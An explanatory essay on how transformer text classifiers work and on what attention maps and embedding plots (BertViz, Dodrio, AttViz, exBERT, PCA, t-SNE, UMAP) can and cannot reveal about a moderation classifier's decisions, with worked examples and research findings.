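# Attention and embedding views of transformer classifiers, and what they can explain to lay users

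## How a transformer classifier turns a text into a label

A text classifier gives a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, abusive or not abusive. Many classifiers are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers (a vector), mixes the vectors together several times, and computes the label from the result. Both the vectors, which researchers call embeddings, and the attention weights, which set how much of each vector goes into the mix, are easy to draw. Vaswani and colleagues included pictures of attention weights in an appendix and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. Such pictures may not show why a text got its label, or be useful to someone who has never trained a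 model. Judging whether they do either requires knowing what the numbers mean, so this section explains the computation first.

In an invented example, someone posts the comment "You are not an idiot" under a news article. A moderation classifier gives it a score of 0.82 for "abusive", and the site removes it because the score is above 0.5. This kind of mistake is common. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors, includes sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that nobody in some group deserves to die. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) counts 133 of these sentences. Two classifiers built on BERT, a language model from Google, got 12.8% and 12.0% of them right, and a commercial classifier got 3.8%. Those results are old and concern hatred of groups rather than insults to one person, but *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports much the same weakness in Google's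 Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Inserting "not" hardly changes its score.

High overall accuracy can hide errors of this sort. The toxicity classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) labelled 3,762 of 4,000 test comments correctly (94%), but 118 of the 314 comments it flagged as toxic were harmless. These false alarms tended to be strongly worded political or emotional comments that contained no harassment.

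### From words to vectors

Suppose the classifier in the example is an encoder, a transformer in which every part of the text can exchange information with every other part. The best-known encoder, BERT, dates from 2018 but is still heavily used. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERT's base version was downloaded 90 million times in March 2025. The steps below follow the design described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

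First, software splits the comment into tokens, the units of text that the model processes. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces, so an unusual insult might take up three or four tokens. This example assumes that each of the comment's five words is one token. The software then adds two special tokens, [CLS] (short for "classification") at the front and a separator at the end, for a total of seven.

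Each token then gets an input embedding. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, this is a vector of 768 numbers. It is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for which text it belongs to in tasks that compare two texts. Attention by itself does not take word order into account, so without position vectors, a model that ignores capital letters would give "You are not an idiot" and "Are you not an idiot" the same score.

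The seven vectors then pass through 12 layers. Each layer outputs seven new vectors of the same length, one per token. From the first layer on, each vector also carries information from the other tokens. A word therefore has a different embedding in every context (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*), whereas older methods stored one fixed vector per word.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much mixing occurs by running 408 sentence pairs through BERT-base and using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each input vector would change a later vector. After the first layer, a token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the embedding at its position. After the last layer, it accounted for 10.7%. The rest came from the context. At most positions the original token was still the largest single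 contributor, and a simple learned transformation could recover 93% of the tokens from the final embeddings. But the final vector at the position of "idiot" mixes that word with its context, so a line between two words in a picture of a late layer connects two such mixtures.

### Inside an attention head

The mixing happens in attention heads. A head multiplies each token's embedding by each of three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the head compares its query with every token's key, including its own, by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The head divides each dot product by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. It then applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total.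 This gives the attention weights, which are all between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Finally, the head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the resulting vectors.

For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole procedure fits on one line:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

The softmax works on each row separately, and row *i* of A holds the weights for updating token *i*. The division by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. In BERT-base d is 64, so unscaled dot products would typically differ by 8 or more, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that learning stalls when this happens because the gradients become tiny.

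This example attention head is small enough to compute by hand. Its input is three tokens, [CLS], "not" and "idiot", and all the vectors have two entries.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| not | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| idiot | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

To update [CLS], the head takes the query (1, 2). Its dot products with the three keys are 1, 2 and 4. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 1.41 and 2.83, and the exponentials of these are 2.03, 4.11 and 16.92, with a total of 23.06. The attention weights are therefore 0.09 for [CLS] itself, 0.18 for "not" and 0.73 for "idiot". The output is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.18 × (−3, 1) + 0.73 × (2, 1), or roughly (1.0, 0.9). The same arithmetic for the other two queries fills in the matrix A:

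| Token to update | [CLS] | not | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| not | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| idiot | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An attention map is this table with each cell shaded according to the size of its weight. In the top row, "idiot" would be dark and "not" pale, but how much a token adds to the sum depends on both its weight and the size of its value vector.

A layer of BERT-base has 12 such heads side by side, each with its own matrices, because a single head can only form one weighted average per token. The layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another matrix, which mixes them. It then adds the token's old vector back in through a residual connection, so the layer can amend an embedding rather than rebuild it. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard range, which keeps training stable. A feed-forward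 layer, a small two-step network, then transforms each token's vector separately, followed by a second residual connection and normalisation. Only the attention heads move information between tokens, which is a fair reason to examine them, but an attention map leaves out the other components that change the vectors.

Twelve layers of 12 heads produce 144 attention maps to inspect for a single text. The invented comment has seven tokens, so each map has 49 cells, for a total of 7,056 attention weights. A comment of 100 tokens would produce 1.44 million. A newer encoder of similar size from Weller and colleagues has 22 layers of 12 heads, or 264 maps.

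### From the last layer to the score

The classifier computes the label from the final embedding of the [CLS] token. This token's input embedding is the same for every comment, because the token and its position never change. Any information the final embedding contains about a particular comment must therefore come through attention, either directly from a word or through other tokens that have already attended to that word.

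One last linear layer multiplies the final [CLS] embedding by a matrix with one row of weights per label. This gives one raw number per label, and a softmax turns these into scores that add up to 1. If the raw numbers for the invented comment were 1.1 for "abusive" and −0.4 for "not abusive", the scores would be 0.82 and 0.18. A score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean an 82% chance that the comment is abusive. The site's operators choose the threshold of 0.5, which is not part of the model.

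Training sets the values in all the matrices, in two stages. Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT on books and Wikipedia to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one passage followed another. To make a classifier, a developer adds the final linear layer and continues training on labelled examples. For two labels, the new layer has only 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million parameters in the rest of BERT-base. The second stage has to adjust the old parameters along with the new ones, because the [CLS] embedding is not a meaningful summary of a text before then. The developer never writes a rule about insults or negation. If moderators marked most comments containing "idiot" as abusive, training may well produce a model that scores the word highly wherever it appears.

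### Classifiers built on generative language models

Chatbots use a different kind of transformer, the decoder, which generates text one token at a time. Its attention is causal, meaning that each token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. The software sets the dot products with later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights come out as zero. In the small head above, the top row would become 1, 0, 0, because the first token could take in information only from itself. In the comment, information could pass from "not" to the later word "idiot", but never in the other direction.

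The first token then cannot summarize the text, so a classifier often reads the last one, the only token that can draw on the whole text. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) used both arrangements to test language understanding. The final layer read the first token in their encoders and the last real token, ignoring filler, in their decoders. Nearly half of a decoder's attention map is blank by design, and anyone comparing it with an encoder's has to allow for this, because the blank cells have no bearing on which words matter. One can also skip the extra layer and ask a generative model for a label in words, which Jurafsky and Martin call the most common way of using pretrained models.

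Encoders and decoders are both still useful for classification. Weller and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in the direction of attention and the training task, and the encoders were better at classification for their size. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion, even after the decoder was trained further on the encoder's kind of task. The advantage of decoders is the amount of text they have been trained on. Okada and colleagues adapted models with a billion parameters to produce sentence embeddings, removing the causal restriction from the decoders. The encoder averaged 68.5 on eight English classification tasks, and a decoder with the same training budget averaged 66.4. A decoder that had already been trained on about 10 trillion tokens reached 73.5.

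### What a picture of the model might answer

Suppose a moderator reviewing the removal of "You are not an idiot" opens a picture in which "idiot" is dark and "not" is pale. The moderator might use it to answer at least three questions, which require different kinds of evidence.

If the picture shows the top row of the small head, it is correct by construction about what the model computed. That head gave "idiot" a weight of 0.73.

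Explaining what the prediction depended on means accounting for the score of 0.82 and all the components that produced it, but the picture may show only one of the 144 attention heads. The explanation would have to show whether the score falls below the threshold when "genius" replaces "idiot", or whether "not" made any difference.

The moderator might conclude that the classifier overlooked the negation, that the site bans the word, or that the commenter must have meant it sarcastically. The arithmetic cannot show which of these conclusions people draw, so finding out requires a study of people.

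An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model's prediction depended on, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

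Better decisions by users are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also held that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

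They also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of text. For example, a highlight on "idiot" could be a good explanation of why the classifier removes "You are an idiot" but a poor one of why it removes "You are not an idiot", while looking equally convincing in both cases.

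## What attention views display and how experts use them

An attention view is a picture of some of a model's attention weights. There are usually too many weights to draw at once, so whoever makes the picture has to choose a layer, one or more of its heads, and a row of each head's matrix, and decide whether to average the heads. Any of these choices can change what the picture seems to show about a prediction.

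### Two pictures of one prediction

The small head worked out by hand earlier, head A, gave "idiot" a weight of 0.73 when updating [CLS]. Suppose the same layer contains a head B with most of its weight on "not".

| What the picture shows | [CLS] | not | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, [CLS] row | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Head B, [CLS] row | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Average of A and B, [CLS] row | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
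| Head A, "idiot" row | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A moderator who saw only head A would probably think the classifier had missed the negation, while one who saw only head B would think the opposite. The score is 0.82 whichever head is shown. Averaging the heads makes the two words look equally important, although neither head weights them equally.

The choice of row also matters, because each row shows the weights used to update a different token. In the last layer, only the [CLS] row can affect the label, because the classifier uses only the final [CLS] embedding. The full comment has seven tokens, so six of the seven rows in every last-layer map have no effect on the score. Some tools instead add up a column to show the total weight a token receives, but in the last layer most of that total comes from these irrelevant rows. In head A, the "idiot" column adds up to 1.71 and the "not" column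 to 0.72.

Whether a view shows attention heads separately or averaged sometimes depends on the software's defaults. According to *Model outputs*, in Hugging Face's documentation for the widely used Transformers library, a model returns one array of weights per layer, with a separate matrix for each head. *MultiheadAttention*, in the documentation for another library, PyTorch, describes a ready-made attention layer that averages the weights across heads unless the programmer turns this off. Two developers could therefore draw quite different pictures without either having considered whether to average the heads.

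### BertViz

The free tool BertViz leaves these choices to the user. Vig (2019) described its three views in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*.

The head view lists the same tokens in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. A token attends to the tokens whose value vectors go into its update. Thicker lines show larger weights, and each head has its own colour. The user picks a layer and some heads, and can select a token to see only its lines. This view suits close examination of a few heads on one short text.

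The model view is a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The thumbnails are too small to show the words, but they show the overall shape of each attention pattern, and clicking on one enlarges it. An expert can use this view to decide which of BERT-base's 144 heads are worth examining.

The neuron view shows how a head computes its weights. For a selected token, it displays the query, every key, the entry-by-entry product of the query with each key, the dot products and the softmax. In head A, the query for [CLS] is (1, 2). Multiplying it entry by entry with the keys gives (0, 2) for "not" and (2, 2) for "idiot". The second entries are equal, so "idiot" gets the larger weight only because its first entry is larger. A real head in BERT-base has 64 entries to compare, which the view shows as coloured cells.

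Vig gave one use case for each view, and used the head view to look for bias in GPT-2, an early generative model from OpenAI. Vig gave the model the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". The continuations implied that the speaker was the nurse after "She" and the doctor after "He". In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". The generated sentences are already evidence of bias, and the head view shows where in the model it may arise. Vig thought that this could help people control the bias, but the example uses only two prompts and Vig did not try altering the head, so the head is only a possible source of the bias.

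For the model view, the task was to find heads relevant to paraphrase detection, where a classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Heads that connect words across the two sentences seem the natural candidates. Users can quickly pick them out by their cross-hatched shape in the thumbnails, but the shape doesn't show whether the classifier's decision depends on them.

Vig used the neuron view to examine a GPT-2 head whose attention weights fade with distance. The queries were nearly identical for every token except the first, which suggests that the words themselves hardly affect this head. A few vector entries appeared to produce the fading. Vig proposed, but did not test, that changing those entries could lengthen or shorten the head's range, for instance to suit scientific texts or children's stories.

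### Patterns in BERT's heads

A pattern in one sentence could be a coincidence. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured how regular such patterns were by running BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. On average, four heads put more than half their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token. Other heads, mainly in the lower layers, spread their weight so widely that they usually gave no word more than 10%. Many heads also put high weights on the separator token, which carries no meaning of its own.

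The same researchers then tested whether any heads followed grammar. They took newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked the grammatical relations, and counted how often a word's largest weight fell on the word it was related to. For comparison, they used a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word. These are some of the results, as percentages correct:

| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
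|---|---|---|
| Article to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive to its noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The first three rows are striking because nobody had taught BERT these relations directly. The fifth row shows why the comparison is needed, since a head that is right 70% of the time is less impressive if a rule that ignores grammar does equally well. No single head was good at grammar in general, but a small classifier trained on the attention weights of all the heads, together with standard word vectors, found the correct related word 77% of the time. Clark and colleagues do not list negation among the relations, so their results do not show whether some head reliably connects "not" to "idiot".

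One head also did fairly well at coreference, which means working out which earlier phrase a word such as "she" refers to. It chose a correct phrase 65% of the time, compared with 27% for picking the nearest candidate and 69% for a simple rule-based program.

In the last layer, the weights in the [CLS] row, which are directly relevant to classifiers, had an average entropy of 3.89 nats. Entropy measures spread, and a head that divided its weight evenly among about 49 tokens would have the same value. A picture of that row would therefore be pale nearly everywhere.

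All of these results describe one 2018 model, BERT, before fine-tuning for classification. Fine-tuning changes the matrices that produce the attention weights, so a developer who builds a moderation classifier on BERT cannot assume that the direct-object head still tracks direct objects, and would have to measure it again.

Later models also have heads with recognisable patterns. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that anyone can now browse over 36,000 heads from 37 models on the website Neuronpedia. Their example is an induction head in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small generative model. When a phrase is repeated, this head attends to whatever followed the current token the first time, which helps the model repeat a long species name correctly.

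The tool behind that collection comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and found reasons to be careful about naming heads. One early head was known for connecting line breaks, which lets the model keep track of line width. It also connected the pieces of long words and the two pieces of a year such as 1776, which the software splits. Luger and colleagues concluded that what a head does across all kinds of text rarely matches what one would infer from a narrow task. The grammar tests on BERT were also narrow, since the score for articles measures only what the head does with articles. Luger and colleagues did not repeat those tests, and they studied generative models, so their work doesn't show whether newer encoders contain the same grammatical heads as BERT.

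### Dodrio, AttViz and exBERT

BertViz users have to recognise patterns themselves. Three other tools from the same period add information to help with this, and each addresses a different question.

| Tool | Question it addresses | Intended users | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertViz (2019) | Which tokens does a head connect, and how does it compute the weights? | People who can run Python notebooks | Three use cases |
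| exBERT (2019) | What do selected heads attend to, and what changes when a word is hidden? | Researchers with hypotheses to test | One case study |
| AttViz (2020) | Which tokens have high weights along the text, and what did the model predict? | A "wider audience", though someone must first export the weights with Python | Examples from BBC news |
| Dodrio (2021) | Which heads match grammar or sentiment? | Language-technology researchers and practitioners | Three case studies, with a user study planned |

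*DODRIO* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) starts from an overview that shows every attention head as a circle. A head is blue if its weights match grammatical relations, using the test from Clark and colleagues, and red, for semantic, if the tokens that receive the most weight also have strong sentiment. The user can open a head to see its weights next to a diagram of the sentence's grammar. In a film review containing the words "it provides a fresh view", Wang and colleagues opened a semantic head and found that "it" attended strongly to "film", which is what the pronoun refers to.

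The size of each circle shows the head's "importance", a term that could easily mislead. By default, Dodrio takes the largest weight in the head's map and averages it over the dataset. A big circle therefore means that the head concentrates its weight, whether or not any prediction depends on it. When Wang and colleagues loaded DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, all the circles were the same size because every head scored close to 1. Dodrio can also calculate importance from gradients, which is closer to the word's ordinary meaning.

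AttViz (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) is the only one of the four tools designed mainly for classification. It shows the text with the weights beneath each token and the probability of each label above. It also plots the mean, maximum, minimum and spread across heads as lines running along the text. In a news item that BERT correctly classified as business, "trillion" and "uk" had high values. Škrlj and colleagues considered the tool most useful for hate speech and similar texts, where individual words carry the key information.

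The weights in AttViz, however, are an unusual selection, taken from the diagonal of each matrix, where a token attends to itself. In head A, the diagonal is 0.09 for [CLS], 0.14 for "not" and 0.40 for "idiot". The 0.40 is the share of its own value vector that "idiot" keeps in its update. The 0.73 that goes from "idiot" to [CLS] does not appear. Clark and colleagues had found that most heads in BERT put little weight on the current token, so the diagonal is also a small part of the total. Škrlj and colleagues noticed that the first token stood out in most of their texts, and suspected that the model's earlier training might be the cause. A display of each word's relation to itself seems a poor fit for "You are not an idiot", where the meaning depends on how "not" and "idiot" combine.

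With exBERT, the user can add up the weights of any set of heads in a layer and hide a word behind BERT's mask token. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *EXBERT*, hid the word "escape" in a sentence about a girl who takes refuge in a pub from the noise outside. In an early layer, the mask token's largest attention weight was on itself. By the middle layers, a search for similar embeddings in an annotated book returned mostly verbs, which suggests that the model had inferred from context what kind of word was missing. Someone studying the moderation classifier could hide "not" the same way and see which weights change. The display would not show the effect on the score, which would need a separate check.

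The evaluations in the table are case studies by the people who built the tools. They show that the builders can find something with a tool, usually something they already knew how to look for, but they provide no evidence about how often other users would reach a correct conclusion. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had done little to evaluate how effective such tools are. Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) later compared their own tool with its rivals, and report in *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* that it improved accuracy on analysis tasks and reduced the time needed to identify errors. However, users can do such tasks well without knowing why a classifier chose a label.

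### From a pattern to a test

Experts mostly use these views to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means. Luger and colleagues describe in detail one such investigation of an attention head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5.

They began with a list of the tokens with the highest average weights. Most were places, and some were people or sports teams. In one text about basketball, "Knicks" attended to "Kidd" but "Nets" did not, even though Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This was evidence against the guess that the head connects teams with their own players.

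They then typed in their own sentences. "Madrid" attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who did play for Real Madrid. "Europe" attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list. Their new hypothesis was that the head connects a group with the item that does not belong to it.

To check this on more texts, they generated 185 sentences that each named five cities as belonging to one country when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. They also compared the head's queries and keys directly and found that the query for a country pointed away from the keys of its own cities.

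Results were messier on ordinary text, where some passages with high weights did not mention places and others mentioned places in only one region. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the attention weight from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase was 0.87. When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries it was mostly higher than that, with a median of 0.27. The cause was an earlier head, which had copied information from the name of a Zambian charity into the vector at "a". An attention map shows only a line from "Ivory" to "a", and nobody could work out the reason from those two words.

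The attention view was useful for most of this work. It led to the first guess and provided grounds for rejecting it. The 98% figure is also a count of attention weights, which is appropriate because the hypothesis was about where the head attends. Replacing Ivory Coast was an intervention on the input, but the effect measured was still a change in attention. None of these steps established what the model would have written if the head had behaved differently.

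For a classifier, the last step has to involve the label. Suppose an engineer sees the dark "idiot" in head A and guesses that the head picks out insults. The engineer could collect several hundred comments and count how often the largest weight in the [CLS] row falls on an insult. The collection should include comments without insults, because the weights have to add up to 1 and some token will be dark in every picture. It should also include harmless uses, such as a comment about Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*. Testing a wide range of cases can reveal unexpected limits. Luger and colleagues expected their year-connecting head to work for every year from 1000 to 1999, and they discovered that it stopped at 1986 only by trying the years in turn.

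If the pattern holds up, the engineer knows something about head A, but not whether it matters to the removal of the comment. To find out, the engineer can replace "idiot" with "genius", delete "not", or switch off the head, and read the new score each time, none of which requires the attention view. If switching off head A only moves the score from 0.82 to 0.81, the head may well pick out insults, but this decision hardly depended on it.

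### Practical limits

Attention views work best on short texts because the number of weights grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 512 tokens has 37.7 million weights in BERT-base, and no screen can show even one of the 144 maps legibly. The *BertViz* documentation warns that the tool may run slowly on long inputs or large models, and that some views crash on Google's free notebook service when the text is long. It recommends loading only some of the layers. Seo and colleagues combine the weights between tokens into weights between sentences. A document of 20 sentences then needs only 400 cells, but the view no longer shows separate weights for words such as "not" and "idiot".

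Words that the software splits into pieces cause a different problem. This happened to about 8% of words in the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues used. Suppose "idiot" were split into two tokens, with attention weights of 0.40 and 0.33 from [CLS]. A map of tokens would show two medium-grey fragments instead of one dark word. Clark and colleagues added up the weights going to a word's pieces, which gives 0.73 here, and averaged the rows for its pieces, so that each row still adds up to 1. A tool that averaged in both directions would give "idiot" only 0.37 and make rare words look less important than common ones. Rare words and deliberate misspellings are frequent in abusive comments, so a moderation team would run into this problem often.

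The software may also never produce attention weights that can be drawn. The basic way to compute attention builds the whole matrix in memory. Faster code gets the same output by working through the matrix in small blocks, without storing all of it. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, from version 5.12.0 of the Transformers documentation, lists several of these faster implementations. The default is one of them and cannot return the weights, so a developer who wants an attention map has to select the slower "eager" code. The sample code for BertViz requests the weights without selecting an implementation, so it may need that setting today. PyTorch's own attention layer returns weights by default, but its documentation recommends turning them off for the best performance. Since all the implementations perform the same computation, a developer with a copy of the model can rerun a disputed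 comment with the slower code and draw the map then.

Attention views require a copy of the model. BertViz can draw the head and model views for any standard transformer whose weights are available, but its neuron view works only with modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. If a news site sends a comment to an outside company's service and gets back only a score, such as 0.82, its moderators can't use these tools. They can still edit the comment and send it again to see whether the score changes.

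## What plots of token embeddings display

Attention maps do not show the vectors that the attention weights combine. An embedding plot draws those vectors as dots, with similar vectors meant to land close together. But a BERT-base vector has 768 numbers and a screen has two dimensions, so the plot discards most of the information. The information that remains depends on which vectors are plotted and how the software reduces them.

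### Making the plot

Suppose the news site's engineers want to see how the moderation classifier represents 2,000 comments. They first choose a layer and collect vectors from it. Taking every token's vector gives seven dots for "You are not an idiot". Taking only the final [CLS] embedding gives one dot per comment, which suits questions about labels because the classifier computes the score from that vector. They then project the vectors to two dimensions and colour the dots by word, by the moderators' label or by the predicted label. Three projection methods are common, and none normally uses the colours to place the dots.

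Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance. The plot shows each vector as a dot, placed by its position along these two directions. This can shrink the distances between vectors but never stretch them, so dots that are far apart represent vectors at least that far apart, but dots that are close together may represent very different vectors.

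The method t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) starts by turning distances into affinities. The affinity of vector *i* for vector *j* is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all vectors except *i*. This is a softmax again, so the affinities of one vector add up to 1. The software picks each width σᵢ so that every vector has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then moves the dots around until affinities computed from their positions on the screen match these as well as possible. Distant vectors all have affinities near zero, so their exact distances hardly matter.

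UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) has a similar aim. It links each vector to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, then pulls linked dots together and pushes others apart. Both methods involve chance, so two runs on the same vectors can give different pictures.

| Method | What it tries to preserve | What it often loses |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The directions of greatest variance, and so the larger distances | Small but consistent differences |
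| t-SNE | Which vectors are close neighbours | Distances between clusters, and how dense or distinct they are |
| UMAP | Which vectors are close neighbours, often with more of the overall layout | Much the same as t-SNE |

*Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a tool for mapping data analyses with UMAP, ranks the features of such a map by how reliably readers can interpret them. Closeness is the most reliable, followed by cluster membership and then large gaps, while the axes have no meaning. A large gap suggests that two items are unrelated, but a gap twice as large does not mean they are twice as unrelated.

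### Looking up neighbours

The Embedding Projector, a free tool from Google, offers all three methods in a web browser. When the user selects a dot, the tool lists its nearest neighbours by distance between the full vectors, so the user can check whether dots that are close together on the plot are also close in the original data. The tool is also part of TensorBoard, Google's dashboard for machine-learning experiments. Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022), in *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models*, thought that TensorBoard could help developers improve accuracy but was not necessarily good for explaining results.

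Hoover and colleagues' exBERT tool compares full token vectors without projecting them first. They had it search an annotated copy of *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 tokens with vectors closest to a given token's, show each match in its sentence, and count the matches' grammatical categories. In their "escape" example, the matches were mostly punctuation and words like "the" at an early layer, and mostly verbs in the middle layers.

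A search avoids the distortions of a plot, but its matches depend on the book. It always returns 50 words, even if none is a good match, and a children's novel from 1900 probably has few good matches for an insult in a comment section. Hoover and colleagues also removed special tokens from the book so that every match would be a word. A search for [CLS] would therefore return words, even though the classifier uses the [CLS] vector to represent the whole comment.

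### Why distortion is unavoidable

Three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at that same distance from all three has to sit outside the plane, above or below the centre of the triangle. Drawing the four points as a square makes two of the six distances, the diagonals, 41% longer than the other four. Each further point needs another dimension, so up to 769 vectors of 768 numbers can all be equally far apart.

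Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that for nearly all large patterns of neighbours, a plot in two or three dimensions cannot keep neighbours close and everything else further away, even if it does not preserve the distances themselves. They cite an older theorem that nearly every pattern among *n* points needs at least *n*/15 dimensions if one cut-off distance has to separate neighbours from non-neighbours, which is more than 130 dimensions for 2,000 comments. Patterns in which every point has the same small number of neighbours need far fewer dimensions, but usually still more as the number of points grows. Most of the patterns in these theorems look random, and comments are not random, so the theorems rule out a general guarantee but do not show how bad a particular plot is.

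Adding the same constant C to every squared distance does not change a t-SNE plot. It multiplies each exponential in the affinity formula by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels out, so the affinities stay the same. For example, suppose two clusters have distances of 1 within each and 3 between them. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. Vectors in different clusters were three times as far apart as vectors in the same cluster and are now only 4% further apart, but t-SNE can still draw the same two separate clusters.

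Adding the same constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change a t-SNE plot. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to show that any clustered t-SNE plot could also come from data with almost no separation between the clusters. The paper constructs such data for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two plots are nearly indistinguishable. UMAP lacks the exact property but also gives similar plots for both datasets. The constructed data keeps the order of the distances, so the plot is still right about which cells are closest to each other. Ignoring a constant can even help, because random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. But the gap between two clusters in a t-SNE plot can't show how different two groups of comments are.

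### How people misread the plots

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) tested how much UMAP plots change between runs, using 31 datasets and up to 1,000 runs for each. On some datasets the number of visible clusters changed, so two analysts using identical settings could count different numbers. Patterns that appear in every run can also be false, so the usual advice to run the method several times and trust what stays the same can fail. For example, a plain bell-shaped cloud of points in three dimensions gave nearly the same plot every time, with the same dense and sparse patches that did not exist in the data.

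To reduce false patterns, Nylund and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the vectors before each run, then plotting each dot's median position across runs. Noise of 1% or 5% weakened these patterns without much loss of quality. They have not yet tested whether people draw better conclusions from these plots.

They also describe a project to sequence the genomes of a million US volunteers, which published a UMAP plot with dots coloured by self-reported race. Critics objected that the plot's tidy clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

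Researchers often misread t-SNE and UMAP plots. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools. Of these, 75 used t-SNE, 31 used UMAP, and 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. Many researchers used t-SNE or UMAP to judge distances between clusters, which PCA suits better. Others coloured the dots by class to explain how a classifier tells classes apart, even though t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate the gaps. From interviews, Jeon and colleagues concluded that researchers misused the methods mainly because they knew too little about them, and that academic papers warning about the problem had not helped.

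*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviews 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. PCA was by far the most common method, and researchers often misused it to find clusters, which it does less well than t-SNE or UMAP. One paper treated the four quadrants of its PCA plot as four clusters. Others labelled the axes of t-SNE and UMAP plots as if the axes had meaning.

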